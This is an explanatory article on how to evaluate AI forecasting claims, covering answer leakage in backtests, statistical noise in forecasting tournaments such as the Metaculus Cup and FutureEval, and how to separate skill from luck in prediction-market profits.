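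They did find one probable leak, though its size is very uncertain. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made live, which cannot contain later information. GPT-5.5's advantage over live forecasts from two older OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff of December 2025, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. However, only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and the same test showed drops of up to 0.048 at dates that were not any model's training cutoff. In the earlier test, the drop for GPT-5.5 was 0.034, which was not significant.

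Adding a sound estimate of the average leak to a backtest's Brier score corrects for the leak, so a score of 0.150 with a leak of 0.024 becomes 0.174. But it would be wrong to add 0.078 to GPT-5.5's score, because that figure describes questions near the cutoff and may include side effects like those in the planted test. Zhang and Stadie don't claim that it applies to older questions.

### Sealed archives

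Preventing a leak is usually better than estimating it afterwards. FABench's main defence is an archive of 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all saved before the forecast date of 1 July 2026. The archive's ranking uses no later information either. Agents can also search the live web through the reviewing model described above, which is given neither the question nor its answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, a rival benchmark whose filter is given the answer. That filter withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast turned out to be right.

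The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both sources. About four-fifths of the benefit of research therefore came from archived pages, which cannot leak later information. The difference between the archive and the full search was not significant for any of the eight models. These results are better evidence of a clean test than the reviewer's record, though that record is also good. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found only 14 that the normal review had wrongly let through. Reviewing cost about $1,200 in all.

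The archive has gaps. In technology, health and culture, adding web search roughly doubled the gain from research, probably because the decisive pages were published by companies and regulators rather than newspapers. Those questions are often about whether something will happen on schedule, so a single leaked page could also settle them, and the scores can't rule that out. Even with a sealed search, answers can leak in other ways. Question writers could see some of the outcomes when they wrote the first release. Most of the models came out after 1 July, and Wang and colleagues infer from their poor scores without search that none had memorised the answers, but a model that remembered a few of them would score about as poorly.

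*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news one day at a time. Its agents start on 24 December 2025 with about 7.1 million archived articles, receive new articles each simulated day, and can revise their forecasts on 330 questions until late March. They have no web access and cannot open the folders for later dates. They must also think of the possible answers themselves. The best agent, GPT 5.5, put the correct answer first on 25% of the questions. Several open-weight models scored worse than if they had made no forecasts. On a few questions that also had Polymarket prices, GPT 5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market, as with the Super Bowl, and sometimes well behind it.

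FutureSim's archive is sealed, but its questions come from Al Jazeera articles about what happened, so the choice of events can still reveal information about the future. The questions are open-ended, so a forecaster can't gain by always guessing yes. Goel and colleagues also filtered out easy questions, but the wording may still contain hints. A run takes 500 to over 4,000 tool calls and more than 10 million tokens, which makes it harder to try hundreds of variants and keep the luckiest.

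The second version of Bench to the Future, from the company FutureSearch, takes a third approach by collecting web pages for each question while it is still open, so nobody has to work out later what was public at the time. The developers have to plan each question set in advance and need a new one for each generation of models. According to Wang and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark, the search tool in Bench to the Future ranks results with today's Google before dropping pages outside the collection. Pages that became famous later can therefore still rank near the top, a risk that FutureSearch acknowledges.

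### Simulated worlds

Testing forecasters on a simulated future blocks all these routes at once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Freeciv project, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities and fight one another. A forecaster gets a report on the world at turn 60, with tables, maps and a history, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a certain civilisation's treasury will exceed a given amount. The computer then plays on, and the answers are available immediately. No website or training set contains them, and there is no betting market to copy.

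Among nine models with complete results, Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would have done better by answering 0.5 every time. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they could read the reports, but they were worse at predicting what came next, especially many turns ahead. In two pilots of causal questions, the researchers switched a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold. All nine models showed small gains, but Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations rather than a full test.

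Evidence that skill at forecasting Freeciv games carries over to real events is limited. Across 30 models, Freeciv scores had a modest rank correlation of 0.43 with ForecastBench scores, where 1 would mean the same order. Even that may partly reflect more capable models doing better at most things. All 4,655 yes-or-no questions also come from just 11 games, so one unexpected war could affect hundreds of answers. Adding more games would fix this fairly easily, but the computer-controlled opponents would still follow simple rules that real governments do not.

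### What to check in a paper

A reader without access to the system or its data can still check most of the routes:

- Find the forecast date and compare it with each model's release date. If the model came out later, look for its score without search, and don't accept a before-and-after comparison as proof either way.
- Take a few sample questions and ask whether the opposite answer could also have been known by the day of the backtest.
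- See where the questions came from. Calendars and markets from before the forecast date are much safer than articles about the outcome.
- Look for more than a date limit on the search tool. A careful paper will describe an archive or a page-by-page review, give the share of pages withheld, and state whether the reviewer could see the answers.
- If the forecasts use statistics or accounts, check whether the figures are the ones first published.
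- Check whether the system could see market prices or crowd forecasts, and whether the paper reports its improvement over them.
- Compare scores with open search and with a sealed archive, if the paper gives both. A large advantage for open search may be honest, but the researchers should explain it.
- Read the evidence behind the most surprising correct forecasts. If a decisive page has no reliable date, set that forecast aside.

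## Reading live tournaments and leaderboards

A live test blocks all of these leaks, and a developer can't rerun its questions until the results look good. But when a contest has hundreds of entrants, the winner may still have come first partly by luck.

### The Metaculus Cup

Each season, people and bots compete in the Metaculus Cup on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or how much Brent crude will cost. The most points go to those whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest. Hindustan Times reports that the summer 2026 Cup had hundreds of entrants, and that AI systems came first, second and fifth. No AI had won before. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

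The number of entrants makes a high placing look more impressive than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own tests, reports that the spring Cup had 1,130 entrants, but only 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A standard Metaculus bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those 54. Points add up over the season, so someone who answers only a few questions has almost no chance of finishing near the top.

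The same applies to the forecasting company Mantic's fourth place in the fall 2025 Cup. *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026), an enthusiastic news item, reports that Mantic's system beat 99% of the human competitors. But only 42 of the Cup's 539 entrants took part regularly, so fourth place was roughly the top tenth of serious competitors.

Bots tend to get lucky at the same time, so three AI systems in the top five may not be three separate successes. When Metaculus surveyed bot developers after another contest that spring, the ten best-placed who replied all used a recent GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. If those models happen to favor the correct outcome on a few big events, most of the leading bots will rise together. Three bots in the top five is also less surprising if many bots entered. With equal skill and independent luck among all regular participants, at least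 three bots would reach the top five about 6% of the time if a fifth of the participants were bots, and half of the time if half were.

The Cup's human competitors are also not the strongest available. The blog Telling the Future (2026) compares the bots' results to exhibition matches, even though the forecaster who writes it works with Preseen and has good reason to play up the results.

### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

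FutureEval is more informative because Metaculus publishes the intervals and chooses the human opponents for their track records. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus posted a new question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

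For the main comparison, Metaculus pools the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another. It picks the bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer and holds out the other questions for the comparison, so the luck that got a bot onto the team doesn't count towards the result.

The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

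If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the two teams gave to it not happening. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. With an average of −1.25, the bots would typically give 59.3% where the Pros gave 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
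|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the interval in the table follows from that p-value. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal.

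In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but the two nearly tied overall because the bots won by more when they did win. A more confident team will often win many questions by a little and lose a few by a lot, even if the two teams are equally accurate on average. The share of questions won is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, for much the same reason as the percentage of correct calls.

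The best human forecasters still outscore individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did, though with this many forecasters, luck will put some in the wrong order. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or slightly better. Adding weaker bots did not help. In summer, the ten-bot team scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

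The spring leaderboard also shows how much of a winner's lead could be luck. Metaculus ranks bots by peer score, which measures each forecaster against all the others, so the average entrant scores zero. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9. The intervals for the top ten were about 8.5 points wide, so the noise in one bot's average was around 2.2 points. If all 173 bots were equally good, the luckiest would average about 2.7 times that, or 6 points. The winner averaged three times as much, and even the lowest average in the top ten was 13.2. Luck therefore can't account for the leading bots' advantage over the ordinary ones. It could easily account for the order within the top ten, since the highest and lowest averages there differed by only 5.7 points, about as much as luck alone could produce.

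### The parity claim on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the start-up Cassi AI, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like judgment because many are about one-off events.

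"Indistinguishable" means only that the data did not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the other systems. A test on few questions can easily miss a real difference, and this comparison has little human data. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, a detailed pseudonymous forum post, that 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their platform questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute must adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

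On the platform questions, the adjustment subtracts the market price's Brier score, so a score of zero matches the market and lower is better. The superforecasters score −0.0173 and Cassi scores −0.0220, which puts Cassi ahead by 0.0047. The two published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so the data are compatible with Cassi being clearly better or somewhat worse. In its caveats, the institute also calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead.

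Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries beat the market price. After a false-discovery correction, 442 were significantly worse and none were significantly better. He exempts Cassi (uncorrected p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (uncorrected p = 0.017) from this correction because other people had singled them out before he ran the test. The exemption is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in 2024, but much less reasonable for Cassi, because the institute named Cassi for coming top on largely the same scores. Multiplying Cassi's p-value by 90, the number of entries that were not clearly worse than the market, gives 0.36.

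The benchmark also gives entrants a shortcut, because each platform question comes with the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. They therefore improved on the price by five or six points, while most entries added nothing to it.

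Figures from this index are comparable only if they are from the same day, because the index is scaled to a pool of questions that changes. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between April and August, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder for the market.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. The company also notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, though this doesn't show how Cassi's system works. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least test both sides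 on recent questions.

FutureEval avoids both problems. Its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same week, talk to one another, and keep their forecasts hidden. It has far fewer questions than ForecastBench, but its near-tie between Pros and bots is better evidence of parity.

### How many questions a live comparison needs

Suppose the difference between two forecasters' squared gaps has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. If one forecaster's true Brier score is better by 0.01, the number of questions at which that gap equals two standard errors is

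questions = (2 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 900.

Even with 900 questions, the better forecaster's measured lead would be statistically significant only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the lead as to enlarge it. Detecting the lead four times out of five would take about 1,760 questions.

A Cup has about 50 questions, so the standard error of the gap between two forecasters is 0.021, and only a gap of about 0.042 would reach two standard errors. The forecaster who is truly better by 0.01 would finish behind the other in about one Cup in three. If all 54 regulars in the spring Cup had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about 0.034 better than average.

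The noise can be smaller than 0.15 if two forecasters mostly agree. The interval that Dominus gives for the superforecasters against the market implies noise of about 0.065 per question. At that level, a gap of 0.01 would reach two standard errors after about 170 questions, which is still more than three Cups provide. In the spring FutureEval season, the noise was about 18 points per question, so Metaculus would have needed about 850 shared questions, rather than the 99 it had, for a gap of 1.25 points to reach two standard errors.

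Because of these numbers, the organisers' conclusions are more modest than the headlines. A single season is nearly always too short to detect the differences that matter to a customer deciding which AI forecaster to pay for. A large difference shows up quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20 points, so 93 questions were enough to establish that they were ahead.

### Linked questions

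All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But a season might include related questions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, whether ships will be able to use the Strait of Hormuz, and how much Brent crude will cost. A forecaster who is right about the attack will probably do well on all three.

If the questions come in groups of m, and the differences between two forecasters have a correlation of r within each group, the effective number of questions is

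effective number = number of questions / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

This is Kish's formula, which applies here because the comparison depends on an average rather than the luckiest result. With 50 questions in ten groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective number of questions is 50/3, or about 17. The standard error rises from 0.021 to 0.037, so a gap must be about 0.073 to reach two standard errors.

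Correlation between events matters only when it makes the differences between the two forecasters' scores correlated too. If both forecasters expected the attack and gave similar probabilities on all three questions, the link between the questions hardly affects the comparison. It distorts the comparison most when they disagreed about the underlying event, and those disagreements decide a contest.

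Metaculus gives some linked questions less weight in its bot tournament. In spring this made little difference. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have led, with eighth and tenth place swapped. The questions that both bots and Pros answer all count equally. Metaculus draws them at random from each week's list, so they are less likely to include a whole group of linked questions. But its confidence intervals treat these questions as independent, so the intervals are probably a little too narrow.

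Linked questions are a bigger concern on ForecastBench. An entrant can forecast one data question for up to eight different dates, and a share price that jumps in the first week will usually still be high in the second. The institute's preliminary leaderboard uses only data questions and can rank a system about ten days after it enters, once at least 225 have resolved. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. The institute's analysis suggests that these early rankings are fairly stable, but 225 results from one ten-day period contain much less information than 225 from a whole year.

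### Why contests reward bold bets

Linked questions also help forecasters who gamble. For example, one might base every answer on a guess about who will win a single election. If she guesses wrong, all her answers fail, but in a contest she wins no less for finishing last than for finishing tenth.

Exaggeration can raise a forecaster's chance of winning even without a single dominant event. Suppose a contest has 50 independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, and 100 entrants who all know this. If everyone honestly answers 0.7, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the draw for first place. If one of them answers 0.9 instead, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. She gains 0.08 relative to each of the others on every question where the event happens, and loses 0.32 on every question where it doesn't. She therefore wins outright if at least 41 of the 50 events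 happen, which has a 4% chance, four times her chance of winning with an honest forecast.

If the questions come in ten groups of five, and the events in each group either all happen or all fail to happen, she needs the events in at least nine groups to happen. Her chance of winning rises to 15%. With 500 independent questions, her chance of winning falls to less than one in a million. Logarithmic scoring, which Metaculus uses, penalizes confident mistakes more severely, but in this example she still needs 41 events or nine groups, so her chances with 50 questions don't change.

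In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued that prizes for the top few places on human forecasting platforms give people a reason to distort their probabilities.

It is hard to say how much bold betting affects the current AI results. The Cup's human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, with no extra money for coming first. But a company that enters a bot mainly wants publicity, and most of that goes to the winner. A team with two bots could even have them bet on opposite outcomes.

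In a survey after FutureEval's fall 2025 season, however, 47% of the top 15 prize-winners said they capped their bots' probabilities to keep them away from 0 and 1, compared with 29% of the winners in the bottom half. The leading developers therefore seem to have been more cautious than the others. This is only suggestive, because the survey covered many features of the bots and some could differ by chance. Metaculus tested 33 features after the next season and found that none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

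Organisers can reduce the problem by asking more questions, avoiding linked ones, or paying in proportion to points. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). The organiser awards one point per question by lottery, and a better score on that question slightly raises an entrant's chance of winning the point. Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. With 100 entrants, each starts with a 1% chance of the point, which rises to 1.1% for someone whose Brier score on the question is 0.1 better than the average of the others.

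An honest forecast gives the best expected score on each question, and so the best chance of winning that question's point. If the questions are independent, honest forecasts also give the best chance of winning the prize. Giving extreme answers in the hope of a lucky streak doesn't help, because even a perfect score on a question raises the chance of winning its point only a little.

The drawback is that the prize becomes nearly random in a short contest. With 50 questions and 100 entrants, an average entrant would expect to earn 0.5 points and a much better one perhaps 0.55, so the best forecaster would hardly ever win. The organiser could publish ordinary scores next to the lottery results, but companies would then compete for the highest ordinary score instead. Readers can judge a forecaster's skill better from its average score against a fixed opponent, reported with an uncertainty interval,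 than from any ranking.

### Repeat performance

The best test of a placing is whether the same forecaster does well again. A new season is a fresh holdout that the developer didn't have to set aside. Because the entrant was identified before the season began, there is no need to correct for the many others who might have won. A forecaster who won by exaggerating is also unlikely to keep winning. The exaggerator in the example, who wins one contest in 25, would win two in a row about once in 600 attempts.

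Placings in the Cups have so far persisted rather weakly from one season to the next. Halfway through the summer of 2026, Astral Codex Ten found that four of the spring top ten were in the top ten again: two people and the bots manticAI and Laertes. Preseen's bot, third in spring, had dropped to about fortieth, and finished the season outside the top five. If placings among 54 regulars were pure luck, about two of the ten would repeat, and four or more would do so about 7% of the time, so the four repeats are slight evidence of lasting skill.

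Human superforecasters have a much better record. They come from the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament that ran for several years. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and that forecasters' results in successive years had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this persistence may come from the organisers putting superforecasters into teams together, since teams generally do better than individuals. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

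A Cup is too short to show whether AI forecasters have less lasting skill than people. Suppose the entrants' true Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.010 and never change, and the noise is the same as in the calculation for two forecasters. The correlation between their scores in two Cups of 50 questions would be only about 0.31, so their rankings would change a great deal from one Cup to the next. With 300 questions per season, about as many as the spring FutureEval tournament had, the correlation would be 0.73.

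Preseen is probably an example. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the company's two bots came second and fifth of 173, with averages of about 18 points and intervals that stayed well above zero. Such scores are hard to get by luck, so the fall to fortieth place probably has more to do with the Cup than with Preseen. But a reader who had seen only the third place in spring could not have known whether to expect third or fortieth next time.

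Mantic has the longest run of good Cup placings. It came fourth in fall 2025, finished in the top ten in spring 2026, and was in the top ten again midway through the summer. If 50 regulars were equally good, a particular one would do this well about once in 300 tries. But the chance that at least one of the 50 would do so is about 15%, so three Cups are not quite enough to rule out luck. The spring FutureEval result is more convincing. Mantic's bot came fourth, with an average of 16.0 and an interval from 11.7 to 20.3.

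Success in a different contest is better evidence of sound reasoning than another good season in the same one, because a shortcut that works in one contest may not be available in the other. Cassi's system led ForecastBench, where entrants see a market price. It also came sixth of 173 in the spring FutureEval tournament, where Metaculus does not supply a market price and hides the Pros' forecasts. Similarly, Liang's bot was leading a bots-only Metaculus contest with a $50,000 prize pool when it won the Cup.

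Comparing seasons is harder for bots than for people because the bots and their rivals keep changing. Developers may update a bot during a FutureEval season, so the same name may refer to different systems at the start and end. A bot can also fall in the rankings without getting worse. The best of Metaculus's own standard-prompt bots came first in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the next. By spring 2026 the best was 18th, mainly because other developers had learned to build better scaffolds.

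A bot can also rank low because it left questions unanswered. FutureSearch's bot had one of the five highest averages in the spring tournament but came 41st, because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions and Metaculus ranks by total points. The rule is sensible, since a high average over 51 questions could easily be luck, but the low rank does not mean the bot forecast badly.

For these reasons, the score against a fixed opponent is a better guide than the rank, and the Pros are the closest thing to a fixed opponent. The bot team averaged 14.5 points behind them over the four seasons in 2024 and 2025, and 0.8 points behind over the two seasons in 2026 (interval about −4.4 to 2.9, where negative means behind). The improvement is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck, although the questions and some of the people will have changed. In November Astral Codex Ten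 wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The 2026 results support "equal", at least for a team of ten good bots and questions that resolve within a few months, but they don't yet support "beat".

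## Reading a record of profits

A trader who makes money on a prediction market has beaten the market price. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries, and few if any clearly did this. The trader's winnings are also other traders' losses, which limits how many big winners luck can produce.

### Turning $35 into $1.94 million

Theo Summer, whom Hürriyet Daily News names as a co-founder of Preseen, multiplied $35 by about 55,000 in seven months on Kalshi.

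A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 20 cents and the event's true chance is 20%, the odds are fair and the buyer's expected profit is zero. Suppose all of Summer's bets were at fair odds. His expected wealth would then stay at $35, however he chose his bets and their sizes. Let p be the chance that he ever reaches $1.94 million, and suppose he stops betting when he does. He can't lose more than he has, so his expected wealth is at least p × $1,940,000. That can't be more than $35, so

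p ≤ 35 / 1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000.

This is an example of Ville's inequality. It limits the chance of ever reaching the sum, so a trader can't get around it by stopping at the best moment and reporting the result. In *Testing by Betting* (2021), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposes using the factor by which a bettor multiplies her money as a measure of the evidence against the odds she bet at.

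Fees make the odds worse than fair, so they don't weaken the limit. SGI Europe gives Kalshi's general fee as 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. That is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract.

A chance of 1 in 55,000 would be strong evidence of skill if someone had picked Summer out before he started. But people heard of him because he won, so we have to count everyone who might have won instead. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026) gives Kalshi's own count of over 30 million accounts in late October. Hinchliffe (2026), in *How Luana Lopes Lara built Kalshi into a $40 billion prediction market*, also gives 30 million users for the year. If each account started with $35 and bet at fair odds, luck would on average turn at most about 540 of them into $1.94 million, because their combined stakes of $1.05 billion would be just enough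 to pay that many winners.

Fewer accounts existed during Summer's run. Tolomia (2026), in *Kalshi surged to 3 million new users by riding the World Cup*, reports that 3 million people joined during the tournament in June and July. That leaves at most about 27 million accounts when the tournament began, which lowers the limit to about 490 winners. Many account holders probably never placed a bet.

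Even so, the limit can't rule out luck. Summer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Assuming the ranking is by how many times traders multiplied their money, luck could produce six such returns if about 330,000 accounts gambled as boldly as possible at fair odds. That is plausible, since it is little more than 1% of all accounts.

### Bold bets and small bets

A bettor at fair odds must be willing to lose almost everything to have close to a 1 in 55,000 chance. She could bet all her money on a 50-cent contract and do the same after every win. She would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning sixteen times in a row, which would turn $35 into $2.29 million.

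Astral Codex Ten points out that AI forecasters, by contrast, can bet on hundreds of markets every week. Suppose Summer had made 200 bets a week for 30 weeks, each risking 2% of his money at even odds on an independent event. To reach $1.94 million, he would have to win about 3,300 of the 6,000 bets. If the odds were fair, he would expect to win 3,000, with a standard deviation of 39, so 3,300 wins would be nearly eight standard deviations above the average. His chance of ever reaching the sum this way would be less than one in 100 trillion. Even if 30 million accounts tried it, the chance that any of them would succeed would be negligible.

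This example requires only modest skill. Summer would need to win 55% of his even-odds bets, or about 57% after fees. He would also have to keep betting 2% of his account as it grew, which means $20,000 a bet once he had a million. Astral Codex Ten notes that a trader may be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. In that case, he would need to win more than 57% of his bets, or bet more than 2% while the account was small.

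Linked bets can make a large profit through luck alone more likely. If the 6,000 bets came in groups of ten that all won or lost together, each group would amount to one bet of 20% of his money. The chance of reaching $1.94 million would rise to roughly 1 in 90,000, close to the limit. Judging Summer's record therefore requires knowing how many separate events he bet on and the largest share of his money he risked on any one of them.

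### Deposits, other accounts and other sources of profit

The limit on a trader's chance of reaching a given sum depends on all the money he put in. If he deposits $35 twenty times and loses the first nineteen deposits, he has staked $700, and his chance of reaching $1.94 million at fair odds is at most 1 in 2,800. Choosing the starting point afterwards has a similar effect. A trader who deposits $1,000, loses all but $35 and then makes $1.94 million could truthfully say that he turned $35 into that sum, but his chance of doing so from his original deposit was at most 1 in 1,940.

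The number of accounts also affects the odds. With ten accounts of $35 each, the chance that at least one reaches the target is up to 1 in 5,500. This is harder to check when traders pool their money, because a single account may hold several people's stakes. One trader told Kalshi in an interview that his group sometimes does this and shares its models.

Even when luck can be ruled out, a trader may have made money without forecasting well. Someone who offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52 earns 4 cents whenever other people accept both offers, without needing an opinion about the event. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades on Polymarket. The successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while the unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. The top 1% of winners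 took 76.5% of the profits.

Speed can also be profitable. A program that reads a court ruling a few seconds before anyone else can buy at the old price. If prices are biased, traders can profit from a simple rule, such as betting against overpriced long shots. All of these are advantages over the market, but none would help much with a question about colds in 2040.

Summer doesn't expect to repeat his success. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, he said that his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and that other people were starting to use similar systems. If he is right, he had real skill at finding bad prices, but his past return is a very poor estimate of his future one.

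### FutureSearch's 6%

FutureSearch's gain of 6% on $100,000 in about three months is a much weaker record. A gambler who starts with $100,000 and bets at fair odds can have as much as a 100/106, or 94%, chance of reaching $106,000 at some point, and could report the gain then.

The chance of being up by 6% on a date fixed in advance depends on the size of the bets. Suppose FutureSearch made 300 independent bets at even odds and risked 1% of the portfolio on each. Luck alone would produce a gain of at least 6% about 34% of the time. If the company had instead made 900 bets of $100 each, luck would produce a profit of at least $6,000, which is two standard deviations above zero, only about 2% of the time. The same 6% can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, and a reader can't tell which without a list of the bets.

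If the larger bets are closer to the truth, the noise in a three-month return would be about 17%. Even if FutureSearch could earn an average of 6% every three months, it would need about eight years to prove its skill, because its average return would take that long to reach two standard errors above zero.

Making some money on a prediction market isn't rare. Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) reports that about 40% of Polymarket users are in profit. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, put the share lower and report that 68.66% of 1.54 million Polymarket wallets (accounts) showed a loss.

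FutureSearch can also cite results from more than one portfolio. According to Astral Codex Ten, one of its founders said the company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blogger believed him but conceded it could be luck. A customer should ask how all three portfolios did over the same dates.

### How many traders have lasting skill

Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can study losers as well as winners. In a working paper covered by The Jerusalem Post, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method for separating skill from luck. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times, keeping its choice of events and the size, price and timing of its trades, but flipping a coin to choose its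 side in each event. They called an account a skilled winner if its real profit beat at least 95% of the replays.

The researchers classed about 3% of the accounts as skilled winners and another 29%, which had made money but failed the test, as lucky winners. About 5% of traders who chose sides by flipping a coin would pass a test at this level, so the 3% isn't strong evidence of skill by itself.

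The follow-up is much better evidence. Of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events, 44% passed again on events the researchers had held back. About 5% would pass by luck alone, and Nechepurenko cites roughly 10% for skilled mutual-fund managers. But Gómez-Cram and colleagues chose the held-back events at random instead of using later ones, so they didn't test whether the skill lasts.

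A record of profits also doesn't show where the skill comes from. Nechepurenko points out that a trader who is good at estimating basketball odds looks the same in this test as one who trades on classified information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant with using such information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. But Akey and colleagues think inside information is unlikely to explain the profits of the largest winners.

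*Whether Is Not When* (2026) tests traders on later events. It covers groups of Polymarket contracts on whether the same event will happen by different dates. The researchers split each account's profit into a part from predicting whether the event would happen and a part from predicting when. They estimate that, among accounts active in at least five groups, 1.4% to 3.8% had skill at predicting when and almost none had skill at predicting whether.

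Of the accounts that did significantly well at timing in the earlier half of the groups, 22.5% also did so in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the other accounts. Accounts with a good record were therefore more than twice as likely to do significantly well later, but most of them did not. Among accounts active in at least ten groups, those with significant timing profits did 62% of their trading by posting offers, compared with 36% for the rest, so some of their profit may have come from quoting prices.

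#### Persistence that comes from how researchers count

Jia and Sun followed 1,101 wallets with good records and tried to predict whether each would make money the next week. Using the previous week's profit and trading activity improved their Brier score from 0.249 to 0.228. But after they removed wallets with no gain or loss in the previous week, the best score was 0.246, against 0.248 for using the average. Most of the apparent persistence probably came from idle wallets, which made no money one week and none the next. Akey and colleagues also found modest persistence from month to month, and warn that it may reflect which accounts enter the sample rather than skill.

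Bets on linked events can mislead researchers as well as customers. In simulations by Jia and Sun, 12.5% to 39.4% of the findings of skill were false when the test treated linked events as independent, and less than 1% were false when the test allowed for the links.

#### Copying the winners

Jia and Sun then copied trades from successful wallets. A simulated account made 283 purchases and gained about $44, but a single bet on the cryptocurrency ether earned $56, and without it the account would have lost about $12. They also made 20 real purchases of about $1 each and lost $3.04. On average, they paid 0.6 cents more per share than the traders they copied, possibly in part because those traders had already taken the cheapest offers.

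Twenty bets are far too few to show that copying never works. But the simulated account is a good reason to check how much of any profitable trader's gains would remain without the biggest win.

### What happened to successful funds and strategies

Mutual funds have much longer records than AI traders. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, compares the results of American share funds with what luck would produce. Their method resembles White's Reality Check, with funds in place of variants and months in place of questions.

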